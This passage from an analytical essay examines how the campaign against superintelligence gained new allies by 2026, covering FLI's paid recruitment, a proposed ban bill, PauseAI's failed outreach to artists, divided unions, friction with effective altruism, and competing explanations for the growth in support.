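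Most of the new allies therefore did not come from the two campaigns that began in the 2010s. They are parents, teachers, actors and churches, many of whom became concerned about AI only after ChatGPT appeared. FLI also sought them out and paid to reach more. *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) puts the budget of its advertising campaign in five states at up to $8 million, about seven times the weapons coalition's entire income in 2020–21. Existential-risk advocates seem to have gained these supporters more through FLI's well-funded recruitment than by inheriting them from earlier campaigns.

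### A bill to ban superintelligence

FLI held a "Pro-Human Assembly" on 15 September 2026. Its listed speakers included Sanders, Bannon, Blackburn, several union leaders and Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, told Curi that politicians should give safety as much weight as innovation. Her example of a good solution was an agreement with Microsoft to protect pupils' data, which is unrelated to superintelligence.

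The same month, Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Reason magazine reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department for AI. Congress has not passed the bill. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

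Sanders fits Baum's argument. He called for a ban on police use of facial recognition while running for president in 2019 and co-sponsored a federal moratorium on the technology two years later. But he has also spent decades attacking large companies of every sort, so his record alone cannot show that his concern about present harms led him to support action on catastrophic risk.

The bill's known sponsors are both on the left, which is a problem for an alliance that prides itself on crossing party lines. Bannon and Blackburn spoke at the same event, but that does not commit them to this bill. Conservatives who want to stop superintelligence may be reluctant to create a new government department to do it. Curi judged it "far from settled" whether these unusual alliances would lead to any public policy. A Republican co-sponsor with a record on child safety would be better evidence that they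 can than another joint appearance.

### Allies who did not follow

If people who join over a present harm usually come to care about extinction, campaigners should be able to recruit them over that harm and wait for their concerns to broaden. A campaigner at PauseAI spent about a year trying this, following the example of veganism, where people who give up meat for the environment often come to care about animals too. The organisers of the Facebook group "Artists Against Generative AI", which had about 80,000 members, agreed to share PauseAI's material, but nobody joined as a result. Media campaigns about copyright did little better.

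The campaigner concluded that PauseAI should put extinction at the centre of everything it does. The group could still hold protests about current events, such as one accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the safety promises it made at the Seoul summit, but the speeches and placards should explain that extinction is the reason to care.

One failed appeal is weak evidence if few people saw it. Suppose one reader in a thousand would normally join. If 2% of the group's members read the post, PauseAI could expect 1.6 recruits and would have about a 20% chance of getting none. If half the members read it, PauseAI could expect 40, and getting none would be strong evidence that members were less willing to join than usual. Facebook shows most posts to only a small part of a group, so the first case may be more realistic. SAG-AFTRA's support for SB 1047 and the declaration also suggests that artists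 can be good allies when somebody approaches their union, even if few of them become activists.

Unions are not dependable allies either. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) reports that some union leaders have embraced AI and that their members are objecting. According to *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026), many unions see reasons to back the AI industry despite forecasts of huge job losses. Construction workers, for example, build the data centres. Unions whose members fear losing work to AI may therefore not support even the regulation of present harms, let alone a pause.

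The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the AI safety movement's new allies do not necessarily share its most extreme fears. This difference need not matter while everyone wants the same law, but it would if companies offered generous severance pay, strict protection for children and a share of the profits in return for permission to keep building more powerful systems. Unions and parents could accept that offer in good conscience, but people who expect those systems to kill everyone could not.

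New allies may also object to the people who have worked longest on catastrophic risk. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the effective altruism movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should take over the lead. Gebru and Torres had made a similar accusation from an AI ethics perspective, but Williams wants to stop the industry from building superintelligence. The declaration hints at the same disagreement. Its preamble attacks an "influential fringe" who favour replacing humanity, and one principle rules out legal personhood for AI. Some effective altruists think that future AI systems might deserve moral consideration, so they could not easily sign the declaration.

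If Williams's view spreads, a broad movement against superintelligence could grow while the organisations that started the field lose influence. That would still count as progress on catastrophic risk. But effective altruists have paid for much of the research on how to control advanced AI, and campaigners who distrust them may also distrust that research.

### Earlier campaigns or better AI?

The growth in support may have little to do with alliances. AI became much more capable in these years, and in September 2026 people inside the industry began to warn of the danger themselves. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned over safety. Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, credits the resignation with drawing wide attention to the subject. Within days some of the industry's most powerful leaders endorsed slowing down, and more than 1,300 employees of AI companies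 have asked governments to make a slowdown possible, according to Team Human.

The dates rule out part of this explanation. The Senate vote, SB 53, the superintelligence statement and the declaration all came before September 2026, so the warnings that month cannot have caused them. The Pro-Human AI Coalition launched on 15 September, as Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) announced. Its founders can hardly have recruited more than 50 organisations in the few days after Coxon spoke out, although the news must have helped them get attention. The warnings explain Team Human much better, since it came afterwards and cites the company heads in support of its plan.

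Progress in AI capabilities is harder to rule out as an explanation, because it could have influenced everything since 2022. It made superintelligence seem closer, and it produced both the chatbots that some parents blame for their children's deaths and the digital copies of performers that actors went on strike over in 2023. Concern about present harms and concern about catastrophe could therefore both have risen without either affecting the other.

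Better AI explains less well which people responded. Everyone could see the same chatbots, but the unions and parents who joined these alliances often already had a specific grievance against AI companies. It would help to compare them with similar groups that had no such grievance. If unions that had never bargained over AI were just as likely as SAG-AFTRA to endorse the ban on superintelligence, the earlier dispute probably made no difference. A stricter test would compare members of the Progressive Caucus who co-sponsored the moratorium on facial recognition with those who did not. Nobody appears to have made either comparison.
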